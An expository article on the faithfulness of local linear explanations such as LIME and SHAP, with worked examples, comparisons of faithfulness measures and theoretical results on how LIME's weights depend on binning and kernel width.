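# Faithfulness of local linear explanations and how to test it with simulated users

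## How a linear model is fitted around one prediction

A local linear explanation is a short list of weighted features given as the reason for one prediction of a machine learning model. A program produces the list by altering the input many times, recording how the model's output changes, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented the best-known such program, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of its many variants.

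The model being explained is treated as a black box, meaning that the explaining program uses only its inputs and outputs. Some models are black boxes because their owners keep them secret, and others are open to inspection but too large for inspection to help. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out for financial regulators that anyone can read off how much each input moves the output of a linear regression, whereas a deep neural network passes the input through thousands or billions of parameters that interact in non-linear ways. LIME works the same way on secret and open models because it needs only unlimited access to send the model inputs and read its outputs.

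People want explanations of single predictions for different purposes, one of which is to contest them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", clear enough to show which personal data went into the decision and how. Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough. On a natural reading of "actually", a plausible reason that had played no part in the score would not be enough either.

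A doctor might want a reason for a prediction before deciding whether to act on it. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare that list with what doctors know about flu. A developer may want to check whether a model has learned anything useful. The same paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Its explanation for one message picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a shortcut that would fail on text from any other source.

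### LIME step by step

LIME first rewrites the input in terms that a person can read. The black-box model may work on word embeddings (long lists of numbers that encode how people use a word) or on the colour values of every pixel, and a weight on one of those numbers would mean nothing to most readers. LIME instead represents a text as a row of ones and zeros with one entry per distinct word in the original, where 1 means the word is present and 0 means it is absent. For an image, each entry stands for a superpixel (a connected patch of similar pixels), and 0 means the patch is greyed out. The original input is therefore a row of ones.

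Next the program makes perturbed samples, which are copies of the input with some features removed. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes exactly how the software does this for text. If the text has *d* distinct words, the program draws a number from 1 to *d*, each equally likely, then picks that many distinct words at random and deletes them wherever they occur. It repeats this 5,000 times by default. The average sample therefore loses about half of its distinct words, so the "neighbourhood" of the original text includes texts that differ from it considerably.

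The program then runs every altered copy through the black-box model and records the output, usually the probability of one class, such as "positive" for a film review. If there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately. The time an explanation takes depends far more on this step than on the size of the training data. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but they needed about ten minutes for a prediction from Inception, a Google image network.

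Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives a small example in which the black-box model is a spam filter and the input is the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". Molnar lists five altered copies of the comment. The filter gives a spam probability of 0.99 to the two that keep "channel!" and 0.17 to the three that lose it, regardless of which other words they keep. The fitted linear model therefore has a large positive weight for "channel!" and a weight of zero for the other words that Molnar reports.

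Copies that have lost most of their words resemble the original very little, and LIME reduces their influence on the fit. It gives each perturbed sample *z* of the original input *x* the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, the setting that decides how fast a sample loses weight as it moves away from the input. A sample at distance zero has weight 1. At distance σ the weight is about 0.37, and at twice that distance it is about 0.02. For text the software uses the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two rows of ones and zeros. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the weight then depends only on the share of distinct words that the program has deleted. Their formula, at the default width, gives a copy without a tenth of its words a weight of 0.98, a copy without half of them 0.50, and a copy without nine tenths of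 them 0.02. Nobody has a principled rule for choosing the width, although the choice can change the explanation, in some cases even the sign of a word's weight.

Now comes the fit itself. LIME looks for a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black-box model, of the form

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

where z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes the altered copy *z*. (The 2016 paper leaves out the constant w₀, but the software fits one.) The best surrogate is the one that minimizes the weighted squared loss

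L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

with f(z) as the black-box model's output and the sum running over all perturbed samples. Each term is the squared gap between the model and its imitation, multiplied by the weight of the sample. A gap on a near copy of the input therefore costs more than an equal gap on a remote one. This is the sense in which the fit is local: LIME makes no attempt to imitate the black-box model on other inputs.

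A surrogate with hundreds of non-zero weights would be as hard to read as many of the models it replaces, so LIME also limits the explanation to *K* features. In the paper's notation, LIME minimizes L + Ω(g), where the penalty Ω is zero if the surrogate has at most *K* non-zero weights and infinite otherwise. An exact search for the best *K* features quickly becomes impractical, because even a review with 35 distinct words offers more than 180 million ways to choose ten of them.

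Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this problem with a two-stage approximation. The first stage uses the Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. When the penalty is high enough, every weight is zero. The program lowers the penalty until *K* features have non-zero weights. The second stage discards the Lasso's weights, which the penalty has shrunk towards zero, and refits those *K* features by weighted least squares without a penalty. The resulting weights, with their signs, are the explanation.

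The current software's default settings differ slightly from this algorithm. According to the LIME documentation's page *lime package*, the default fit is ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the weights instead of their absolute sizes. For explanations of up to six features, the program adds features one at a time; for longer ones, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. Lasso is still available as an option. The switch to ridge regression matters little for ordinary texts, since with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words the penalty is tiny compared with the loss, as Mardaoui and Garreau note. The choice of features could matter more, but their analysis doesn't cover it.

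*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the main alternative to LIME. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It credits each feature with the change in the model's output when that feature is added to those already present, averaged over every possible order of adding features. The credits plus a base value add up exactly to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee also proved that a weighted linear regression much like LIME's yields the same values if a particular weighting formula replaces LIME's, which they consider heuristic.

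### A fit worked by hand

The spam filter was an easy case because a single word determined the prediction. Other cases are often harder, and negation is the standard example. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a later paper that proposes if-then rules as a replacement for linear explanations, shows a LIME explanation in which "not" has a positive weight because the sentence contains "not bad". A reader who applied that weight to another sentence could easily get the model's behaviour backwards. The same problem can arise within the original text, where two words are enough to cause it.

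Suppose a black-box model judges whether a text is positive, and the text is "not good". Deleting words can produce only three other texts: "good", "not", and the empty text. The third column below gives a hypothetical probability of "positive" from the model for each text. All four texts have equal weight in this example so that the arithmetic can be done by hand.

| Text | Entries for "not", "good" | Black-box model | Surrogate | Gap |
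|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| "good" | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.725 | +0.175 |
| "not" | 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.225 | +0.175 |
| (empty) | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.675 | −0.175 |

With equal weights and all four combinations present, least squares reduces to a comparison of averages. The two texts with "not" average 0.25 and the two without it average 0.70, so the weight of "not" is −0.45. The two texts with "good" average 0.50 and the two without it average 0.45, so the weight of "good" is +0.05. The constant has to make the surrogate's average equal the model's average of 0.475, which puts it at 0.675. The fitted surrogate is therefore

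g = 0.675 − 0.45 · not + 0.05 · good

and the last two columns of the table follow from it. A common measure of the quality of such a fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The squared gaps sum to 0.1225, and the squared deviations of the model's outputs from their average sum to 0.3275, so R² is 1 − 0.1225/0.3275, or about 0.63.

The explanation for "not good" thus gives "not" a strong negative weight and "good" a slight positive weight. Deleting "good" lowers the surrogate's output from 0.275 to 0.225 but raises the black-box model's output from 0.1 to 0.4. The explanation looks reasonable, and most readers would probably accept it, but they would be wrong to conclude that "good" raises the black-box model's score in this text.

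LIME's weight of +0.05 for "good" is correctly calculated. It is the average of two effects in this model, where "good" raises the score by 0.4 when it stands alone and lowers it by 0.3 when "not" comes before it. A surrogate with one weight per word cannot represent how the effect of one word depends on another. Adding a term for the two words together, with a weight of −0.7, would reproduce all four outputs exactly. SHAP also gives "good" a positive weight. If deleting a word counts as its absence, SHAP starts from a base value of 0.5 and assigns the same −0.45 to "not" and +0.05 to "good", which add up to the correct prediction of 0.1. Changing the sample weights can change the sign of LIME's weight for "good", which would be about −0.3 if the empty text counted for almost nothing in the fit.

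The positive weight is arguably a fair summary of how "good" affects the score across all four texts, but it is little help to someone who wants to know why this particular text scored 0.1. How much weight to give each view depends on what we require for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the black-box model computes.

On either reading, the explanation does not show the reader that the fit is poor. Least squares returns best-fitting weights for any model, even one that no weights fit well. According to the LIME documentation, the software also computes R², but the list of weighted words does not include it, and a reader could not tell from a value of 0.63 which word to doubt. We can check an explanation of two words against every possible deletion, but 35 words give more than 34 billion combinations of present and absent words, and the reader needed an explanation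 because the model was too complicated to follow. Looking sensible is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, so we have to test explanations in cases where the right answer is already known.

Ribeiro and colleagues built their evaluation around three questions, in this order:

1. Are the explanations faithful to the model?
2. Can the explanations help users decide whether to trust a prediction?
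3. Are the explanations useful for evaluating the model as a whole?

The last two questions reflect a distinction the paper draws early on, between trusting one prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to use it. A user has to see several explained predictions to answer the third question, and the paper offers a procedure for choosing them called submodular pick. Ribeiro and colleagues tackled the first question with models simple enough that they knew which features each prediction used. They tackled the other two with simulated users first and then with people.

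A simulated user is a program that receives what a person would see, such as a prediction and its explanation, and makes the decision the person would make. Researchers can score its decisions against answers they fixed in advance, over far more trials than they could ask of human volunteers.

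## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Ribeiro and colleagues present LIME as a method that explains predictions in an "interpretable and faithful manner". Researchers use "faithful" in several senses, and an explanation can be faithful in one sense but not another. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) broadly define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They add that the field has no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is, or of how to compare two such processes. In practice, researchers choose a property they think a faithful explanation should have and measure it.

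Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that doesn't match how the model made the prediction. This may be the worst possible combination, because the judge will believe the explanation and act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because they measure plausibility. They also argue that researchers should not compare explanations with the reasons people give for the right answer, since the model may have used other reasons or got the answer wrong.

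Better decisions by users are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. An explanation could therefore do well on the second and third of Ribeiro and colleagues' questions, which concern its usefulness, and still fail the first.

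Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. The newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host", which were bad grounds for its predictions, and the explanation was valuable because it listed those words. When an explanation looks absurd, either the model or the explanation may be at fault, and nobody can tell which from the explanation alone.

An explanation method can also be stable without being faithful. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, measure stability by comparing a method's repeated explanations of the same input. LIME draws its samples at random, so its lists can vary from run to run. This variation is a good reason to doubt them, since the model hasn't changed. But a program that returned the same list for every input would be perfectly stable, and we would learn nothing about the model from it. And where a model's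 output changes abruptly, faithful explanations of neighbouring inputs should differ.

### Agreement with the model's outputs

LIME's standard is local fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches the black-box model near the input. LIME minimizes a weighted squared loss that measures the mismatch. The size of this loss depends on the scale of the outputs and the number of samples, so R², computed with the same sample weights, is easier to compare across models. R² is 0 for a surrogate that does no better than a constant and negative for one that does worse.

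Amparore and colleagues compare labels instead of probabilities in their evaluation software, LEAF. They generate samples around the input, record the class that the model and the surrogate each assign, and compute the F1 score. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the surrogate's positive labels that the model also gives, and R is the share of the model's positive labels that the surrogate also gives. Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, object that F1 counts an error when the model's probability is 0.51 and the surrogate's is 0.49, although the two almost agree. They also point out that most samples near an input belong to the same class as the input, which leaves F1 with very unbalanced classes. Their alternative is the average of

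1 − |f(z) − g(z)| / C

over the samples, where C is the greatest possible distance between two sets of class probabilities.

These measures can differ considerably for the same fit. The surrogate for "not good", which is off by 0.175 on each of the model's four outputs, has an R² of 0.63 and a REVEL score of 0.825. Its F1 is a perfect 1 if a probability of 0.5 counts as positive.

Both frameworks also measure agreement at the input itself, called local concordance. LEAF's formula is max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|), and REVEL again divides the gap by C. SHAP should score 1 because its credits add up to the prediction. Amparore and colleagues note that this holds only if the explanation includes every feature, so cutting a SHAP explanation to its top *K* features generally breaks the agreement. They also warn that local fidelity may favour LIME, since LIME chooses its surrogate by minimizing error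 on the same kind of neighbourhood that local fidelity uses.

### Features and deletions

A surrogate can match a model's outputs without using the same features. If a model is simple enough, researchers can read off the features it uses for a given input, called gold features. They can then compute the share of gold features that the explanation includes, as Ribeiro and colleagues do in their first experiment. This doesn't break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using human answers to evaluate faithfulness, because the gold features come from the model, not from people's opinions about what it should have used.

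For a real black-box model no such list exists, so researchers delete features and watch the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight measures, most of which work this way. Two of them need only the set of features *R* that the explanation lists:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

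Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the features that matter should lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, because those features alone should support the prediction. Infidelity, by contrast, uses the weights. For each random deletion, the sum of the deleted features' weights predicts the drop in the model's output, and infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions. It resembles LIME's loss but measures only errors in predicted changes in output. A surrogate whose outputs are all 0.2 too high has zero infidelity but a positive LIME loss.

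Measures of this kind can disagree about which of two explanations is better. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities that a review is positive.

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "superb, not bad" | 0.95 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 |
| "superb, bad" | 0.50 |
| "superb" | 0.90 |
| "not" | 0.40 |

One explanation of the full review lists only "superb", and another lists only "not". Deleting "superb" lowers the model's output by 0.25 and deleting "not" lowers it by 0.45, so "not" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, where a larger drop is better. Keeping only "superb" lowers the output by 0.05 and keeping only "not" lowers it by 0.55, so "superb" is better by sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

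They don't conclude that one of these measures must be wrong. A reader can take a list of words to mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Both readings are compatible with the demand for accuracy, so the choice between them must depend on the explanation's purpose. Their example is American credit law, which requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. The official guidance says that these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" but prescribes no single method for choosing them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the factors that account for most of the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. Two lenders with the same model but different reference profiles could then give the same applicant different reasons.

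### Consistency and sufficiency across inputs

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, judge an explanation by what the model does with other inputs. Write e(x) for the explanation of x, and let x′ be a random input of the kind the model will meet in use. They define

consistency = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) also holds for x′ )

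where f is now the predicted label. Imagine a model that labels a photograph "savannah", with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency is the share of photographs with that same explanation that the model also labels "savannah". Sufficiency covers every photograph that contains a zebra, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". (It shares only its name with the deletion measure, since nobody removes anything from the photographs.)

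Dasgupta and colleagues show that SHAP has perfect consistency, because two inputs with identical credits must have identical predictions. LIME does not have perfect consistency, and its surrogate may not reproduce the model's output even at the input it explains. Sufficiency is harder to apply to either method, because a list of weights fitted around one loan application doesn't specify which other applications it covers. An explanation such as "the photograph contains a zebra" is easier to test, since anyone can check which other photographs it applies to.

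Consistency and sufficiency are difficult to estimate when explanations rarely repeat. The researchers trained a linear model on film reviews and compared several ways of highlighting words in each review. Highlighting the word with the largest coefficient in the model scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency, against 0.37 and 0.48 for always highlighting the first word. Highlighting the whole review scored 0 on both because no two reviews had the same explanation, although the true values are 1. The same problem occurred with SHAP on the Adult census data, where estimated consistency rose from 0.02 to 0.95 after the researchers rounded the SHAP values.

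Consistency also has a weakness that more data can't fix, because it measures how well the explanation alone identifies the label. A program that highlighted "the" in every review the model called positive and "a" in every other review would score a perfect 1, regardless of what the model had used to classify them.

### A feature the model ignores

The difference between these definitions is clearer in a hard case. A lender's model rejects every applicant who has unpaid debts (feature A) and accepts everyone else. The data also include whether a credit bureau has flagged the applicant (feature B), and so far the bureau has flagged exactly the applicants with unpaid debts. The model does not use the flag. A surrogate for this model predicts rejection from B alone.

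This surrogate is never wrong on the lender's data, yet it gives the applicant a reason that played no part in the decision. The table shows its results on the real data and on samples in which all four combinations of A and B are equally common. The deletion measures are for a rejected applicant with A = B = 1, and deleting a feature sets it to 0.

| Measure for the explanation "B" | Real data | Samples that separate A from B |
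|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 | −1 |
| Consistency and sufficiency across inputs | 1 | 0.5 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | needs altered inputs | 0 |
| Deletion sufficiency (low is good) | needs altered inputs | 1 |
| Share of gold features listed | 0 | 0 |

We can detect the mistake only by knowing how the model works or by using samples in which A and B are not linked. If LIME fits a new surrogate to the four combinations of A and B, it gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0, though its penalty may shrink the weights slightly. Altering inputs therefore has an advantage over studying the data as they come.

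The same case shows a problem with one assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A model that uses only A and a model that uses only B agree on every real applicant. A researcher who relied on this assumption and compared the models on real data would treat their reasoning as identical, and would then penalize an explanation method for correctly giving them different explanations. The assumption is reasonable only if "the same predictions" includes predictions for applicants who don't exist.

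How someone uses the explanation determines whether the difference matters. An analyst can forecast the model's decisions on similar applicants equally well with A or B. But if an applicant acts on B and persuades the bureau to remove the flag while she still has the debts, the model will reject her again. B also does not satisfy a right to know what a lender "actually applied".

This model follows a simple rule, so we know what it does when A and B differ, even though that combination never occurs. A neural network trained on the same data would never have seen such an applicant, and its output there might be largely arbitrary. Shanklin and colleagues list unnatural inputs among the known problems with deletion tests. A poor score on a test that uses them can reflect the model's behaviour on strange inputs rather than a fault in the explanation.

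### When fidelity and relevance disagree

Dasgupta and colleagues left open which inputs a linear explanation covers. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, supply an answer: it covers every input to which the surrogate gives the same output as it gives to x. They code each feature as −1 or +1, scale the model's outputs to lie between −1 and 1, and define two errors for a surrogate with weights w:

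fidelity error = E[ ¼(w·z − f(z))² ]

relevance error = E[ ¼(f(z) − f(x))², given that w·z = w·x ]

E stands for the average over random neighbours z of the input. Fidelity error is the disagreement between surrogate and model. Relevance error is calculated only on neighbours that the surrogate cannot distinguish from x, and it does not depend on how well the surrogate predicts. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is the probability that the model gives such a neighbour a different label from x. In their example, an explanation of a loan approval lists an income of at least $65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30%. If the model would reject 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02. One minus this error is the sufficiency measure of Dasgupta and colleagues, calculated on perturbed samples instead of real inputs.

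The two errors are connected if the surrogate is exact at the input, so that w·x = f(x). For the neighbours that it can't tell apart from x, the surrogate's output is then f(x) too, and relevance error is just the fidelity error within that group. The group can't be too small. If the explanation has *k* features and each keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ), where σ controls how close the neighbours stay to x, then at least a share (1 + e^−σ)^−k of neighbours match x on all of them. Hence

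relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error

With five features and σ = 1, which changes about 27% of the features in an average neighbour, the multiplier is about 4.8. A small fidelity error then guarantees a fairly small relevance error, provided the surrogate's prediction at x equals f(x). A small relevance error does not guarantee a small fidelity error.

Koriche and colleagues trained a neural network on each of 16 tabular datasets, eight for classification and eight for regression, and explained ten predictions from each network. They compared LIME with two new methods that accept only surrogates that are exact at x, giving all three the same 5,000 samples per prediction and a limit of five features. LIME had lower fidelity error than the stronger new method on 14 datasets, but it had higher relevance error on 15 and tied on the other. LIME's relevance error was typically 1.3 times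 as large, and in the worst case, a credit dataset, it was 0.043 compared with 0.007.

They argue that LIME gets its low fidelity error by being less accurate at x. Its surrogate failed to match the model's output there in all 160 cases, and its fidelity advantage tended to be larger where the mismatch was larger (a correlation of 0.92). More samples didn't help. On the four datasets where they varied the sample size, LIME had a higher relevance error with 100,000 samples than the new methods had with 100.

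I think this is only part of the reason. Adding a constant to LIME's surrogate would make it exact at x but leave the relevance error unchanged, because the surrogate would still fail to distinguish x from the same neighbours. Requiring exactness presumably helps by leading the search to different features or weights. The classification half of the experiment also put LIME at a disadvantage. LIME usually explains probabilities, but here the networks returned bare labels of −1 or +1, and a sum of five weights can't follow such jumps closely. The results also varied a lot between inputs, so the agreement across 15 datasets is more convincing than the size of any single gap. Still, choosing between these methods by fidelity alone would usually have meant picking the explanation that was less informative about the prediction in question.

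### Reading a flat deletion score

Deletion scores can be hard to interpret even when only one is in use. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, studied models that predict the severity of malnutrition in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features. For 30 test records, they replaced the *k* features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest with their average values and computed

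F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k replaced)| / |f(x)|

They repeated this for *k* = 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82. One of the models was built with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its score with SHAP was 0.620 for every *k*, and its score with LIME fell from 0.622 to 0.620.

The formula gives 1 when the prediction doesn't change, so a score of 0.62 means that the prediction changed by 38% of its original value on average. The paper interprets the score backwards, treating values near 1 as a sign that the features matter, and this error affects its conclusions. It calls LIME's top three features for the neural network, which scored 0.984, "genuinely important", although replacing them changed the prediction by less than 2%. Replacing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%.

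They attribute the XGBoost model's flat score to overconfidence, with predictions so extreme that removing features shifts them by a similar fraction regardless of which features are removed. That is possible, but the flat score is equally consistent with the first three features carrying nearly all the influence, so that replacing another 79 adds nothing. In that case, both explanation methods found the right features. The score at *k* = 82 can't be used to tell which account is correct, because by then almost every feature has its average value and any ranking would give nearly the same result.

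The average also doesn't show how the shifts were distributed. A mean shift of 38% could come from 30 predictions that each moved by 38%, or from about 11 that moved by about 100% and 19 that didn't move. For some records, SHAP gave every feature of the XGBoost model an importance of zero, so its "top three" features for those records were arbitrary.

The flat score does show that, on average, replacing more than three features did not change the size of the shift any further. To find out whether the score depends on the ranking, the researchers would have had to replace three random features, or the three ranked lowest. If those replacements also gave 0.62, the score would be useless for judging explanations of this model; if they gave something close to 1, SHAP and LIME would have picked out features that matter. *Shapley in Context* (2026) describes a test that removes the least important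 features as well as the most important ones. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses random importance values as its baseline. These score about 0 on its rank-based measure of faithfulness, while SHAP scores 0.63 for models of Californian house prices and 0.29 for models of wine quality. The baseline shows that SHAP's ranking was much better than chance even for wine quality, where a score of 0.29 would look poor on its own.

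## When a linear explanation can be faithful and when it cannot

We can also judge LIME by working out mathematically what it returns for models we already understand. If it describes a linear model wrongly, we should have little confidence in its explanation of a neural network. The theory is most developed for tables of numbers, such as loan applications, which LIME handles a little differently from text. It divides the range of each feature into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the training data. An explanation then assigns weights to statements such as "income is between $40,000 and $65,000". LIME represents each perturbed sample as a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means that the sample's value for a feature falls in the same bin as the input's, and 0 means that it doesn't.

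### What the weights measure

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived LIME's weights for a linear black-box model, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b. They assume that the program draws its samples from a normal distribution in which the features are independent and equally variable, and that the bins come from the same distribution. Closeness depends on the original feature values, and the fit has no penalty and no limit on the number of features. With enough samples, the weight of feature *j* then settles near a value that simplifies to

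β_j = a_j × (m_in − m_out)

where m_in is the average of the feature among samples in the input's bin and m_out is its average among samples outside it, both calculated with the sample weights.

The slope a_j is the model's partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes with feature *j* while the other features stay fixed. Each LIME weight is therefore proportional to its feature's partial derivative, and a feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero. But the multiplier in brackets differs from feature to feature. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, LIME gave x₁ a weight of 11.4 and x₂ a weight of −4.1. A reader would think that x₁ mattered almost three times as much, although the two slopes are the same size. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation and x₁ stayed. Even though the model is linear, the surrogate also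 generally fails to match the model's output at the input being explained, because it uses only the bins and not the exact feature values.

Some of these assumptions don't match the software. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, replaced most of them with the default settings and extended the theory to any bounded model. They still assume continuous features, an input within the range of the training data, and no penalty. Omitting the penalty matters little, as with text, unless the kernel width is tiny. More seriously, the theory leaves out the selection of *K* features, so it doesn't cover the short lists that most users see. The formal guarantee is also very loose. For ten features and four bins, it requires more than 10¹⁶ samples, but the predicted weights matched experiments closely with 5,000.

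For a linear model, the default software gives a weight of the same form as before, but m_in is now the average in the input's bin and m_out is the plain average of the other bins' averages. The formula no longer contains the kernel width, so adjusting the width cannot make a feature vanish, though changing the number of bins still can. Suppose the training values of a feature run evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 1.

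| Number of bins | Bin that contains 1 | m_in | m_out | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five bins, the feature gets no weight, no matter how steeply the model's output rises with the feature's value. Garreau and von Luxburg produced near-zero weights for all ten features of a linear model in this way.

With four bins, changing the input from 1 to −1 changes the multiplier from 3.33 to −3.33. The sign change makes sense if we read the weight as a comparison between this bin and the others, since a low income should count against an applicant in a model that rewards income. But someone who reads the weight as a slope will conclude that earning more would hurt the applicant.

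Binning also means that two applicants who share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model approves one and rejects the other. Two almost identical applicants can get quite different explanations if a bin boundary falls between them.

For models that aren't linear, the formula is simplest when the kernel width is large:

β_j = (average output with feature *j* in the input's bin) − (average output with feature *j* in another bin)

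This is the comparison of averages that gave "good" its misleading positive weight in "not good". LIME's default width is large in this sense. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d) for *d* features, and at that width a sample that falls outside the input's bin on every feature still has a weight of 0.51. So LIME's "local" explanation of a table row draws on samples from across the whole training range.

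They also worked out LIME's weights for multiplicative models, whose output is a product of functions of single features. Each feature's weight is a term that depends on that feature's own function, multiplied by a constant that all the features share. A decision tree is a sum of such products, because it assigns a fixed output to each of several boxes, and a point is inside a box when it meets a condition on every feature. LIME's weights for a sum of models are the sums of its weights for each model, so the weights for a tree can be found by adding up the weights for its boxes.

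The results for trees are the least reassuring. In one example, a model has two features with four bins each and outputs 1 in one of the 16 cells and 0 in the rest. For an input in the cell where the output is 1, the formula gives both features a weight of 0.32 at the default width. For an input two cells further up the same column, the first feature still gets 0.23, although the output is 0 in the input's cell and in every cell that touches it. The weight is calculated correctly, because the average output is higher in that column than elsewhere, but it describes a distant part of the model. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that inputs line up with such cells less often when there are many features.

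For every bounded model, a feature that never affects the output still gets a weight of zero, up to sampling noise. This happened with the credit bureau's flag, which the lender's model did not use.

### Choosing the kernel width

People usually justify a small neighbourhood by noting that a smooth function looks straighter up close. LIME doesn't get this benefit, because it scatters its samples widely and then reduces the weight of the distant ones. The formula exp(−D²/σ²) gives the following weights.

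| Distance from the input | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.17 | 0.9999 |
| 3.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.999 |

A sample that differs from the input by one unit on each of 13 features is 3.6 units away. At σ = 0.1, its weight is too small for an ordinary floating-point number to represent, so the computer stores it as zero.

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) showed how the choice of σ affects an explanation. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to classify wines from 13 measurements, and asked LIME for the four most important features with binning switched off. At σ = 0.1, every weight was zero. Raising σ from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines whose results they plotted, the surrogate's R², the share of the variation in the forest's output that it reproduced,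 never exceeded 60% and did not always rise with σ.

They attribute the zeros to the original input, which carries almost all the weight when σ is small. A line can pass through a single point with any slope. The ridge penalty then probably pushes the slopes to zero, because the other samples have too little weight to counteract it.

The weights don't in general tend to zero as the width shrinks, although Garreau and von Luxburg write that they do, without mentioning a penalty. Their own formula for a linear model doesn't contain the width. As the width shrinks to zero, their general formula gives feature *j* a weight equal to the average output in the input's own cell minus the average output when only feature *j* moves to another bin. This difference is a sensible quantity and usually isn't zero. The zeros in their experiments, which used the default penalty, are due more to the penalty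 and the shortage of nearby samples than to locality.

In the same experiments, the sign of one feature's weight depends on the width, for a smooth model of the wine data. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for this reason. Papers also give different values for the default width. Gaudel and colleagues give it as 0.75 for tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg as √(0.75d), and a later paper as 0.75√d. With d = 13 features, these are 0.75, 3.1 and 2.7.

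Gaudel and colleagues propose s-LIME, which draws its samples close to the input. For a table row, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and gives every sample the same weight. For an image, it fades each patch partway to black instead of removing it. As σ shrinks, the samples get closer to the input, and the explanation's feature weights approach the model's partial derivatives if the model is smooth and the explanation is allowed to use every feature.

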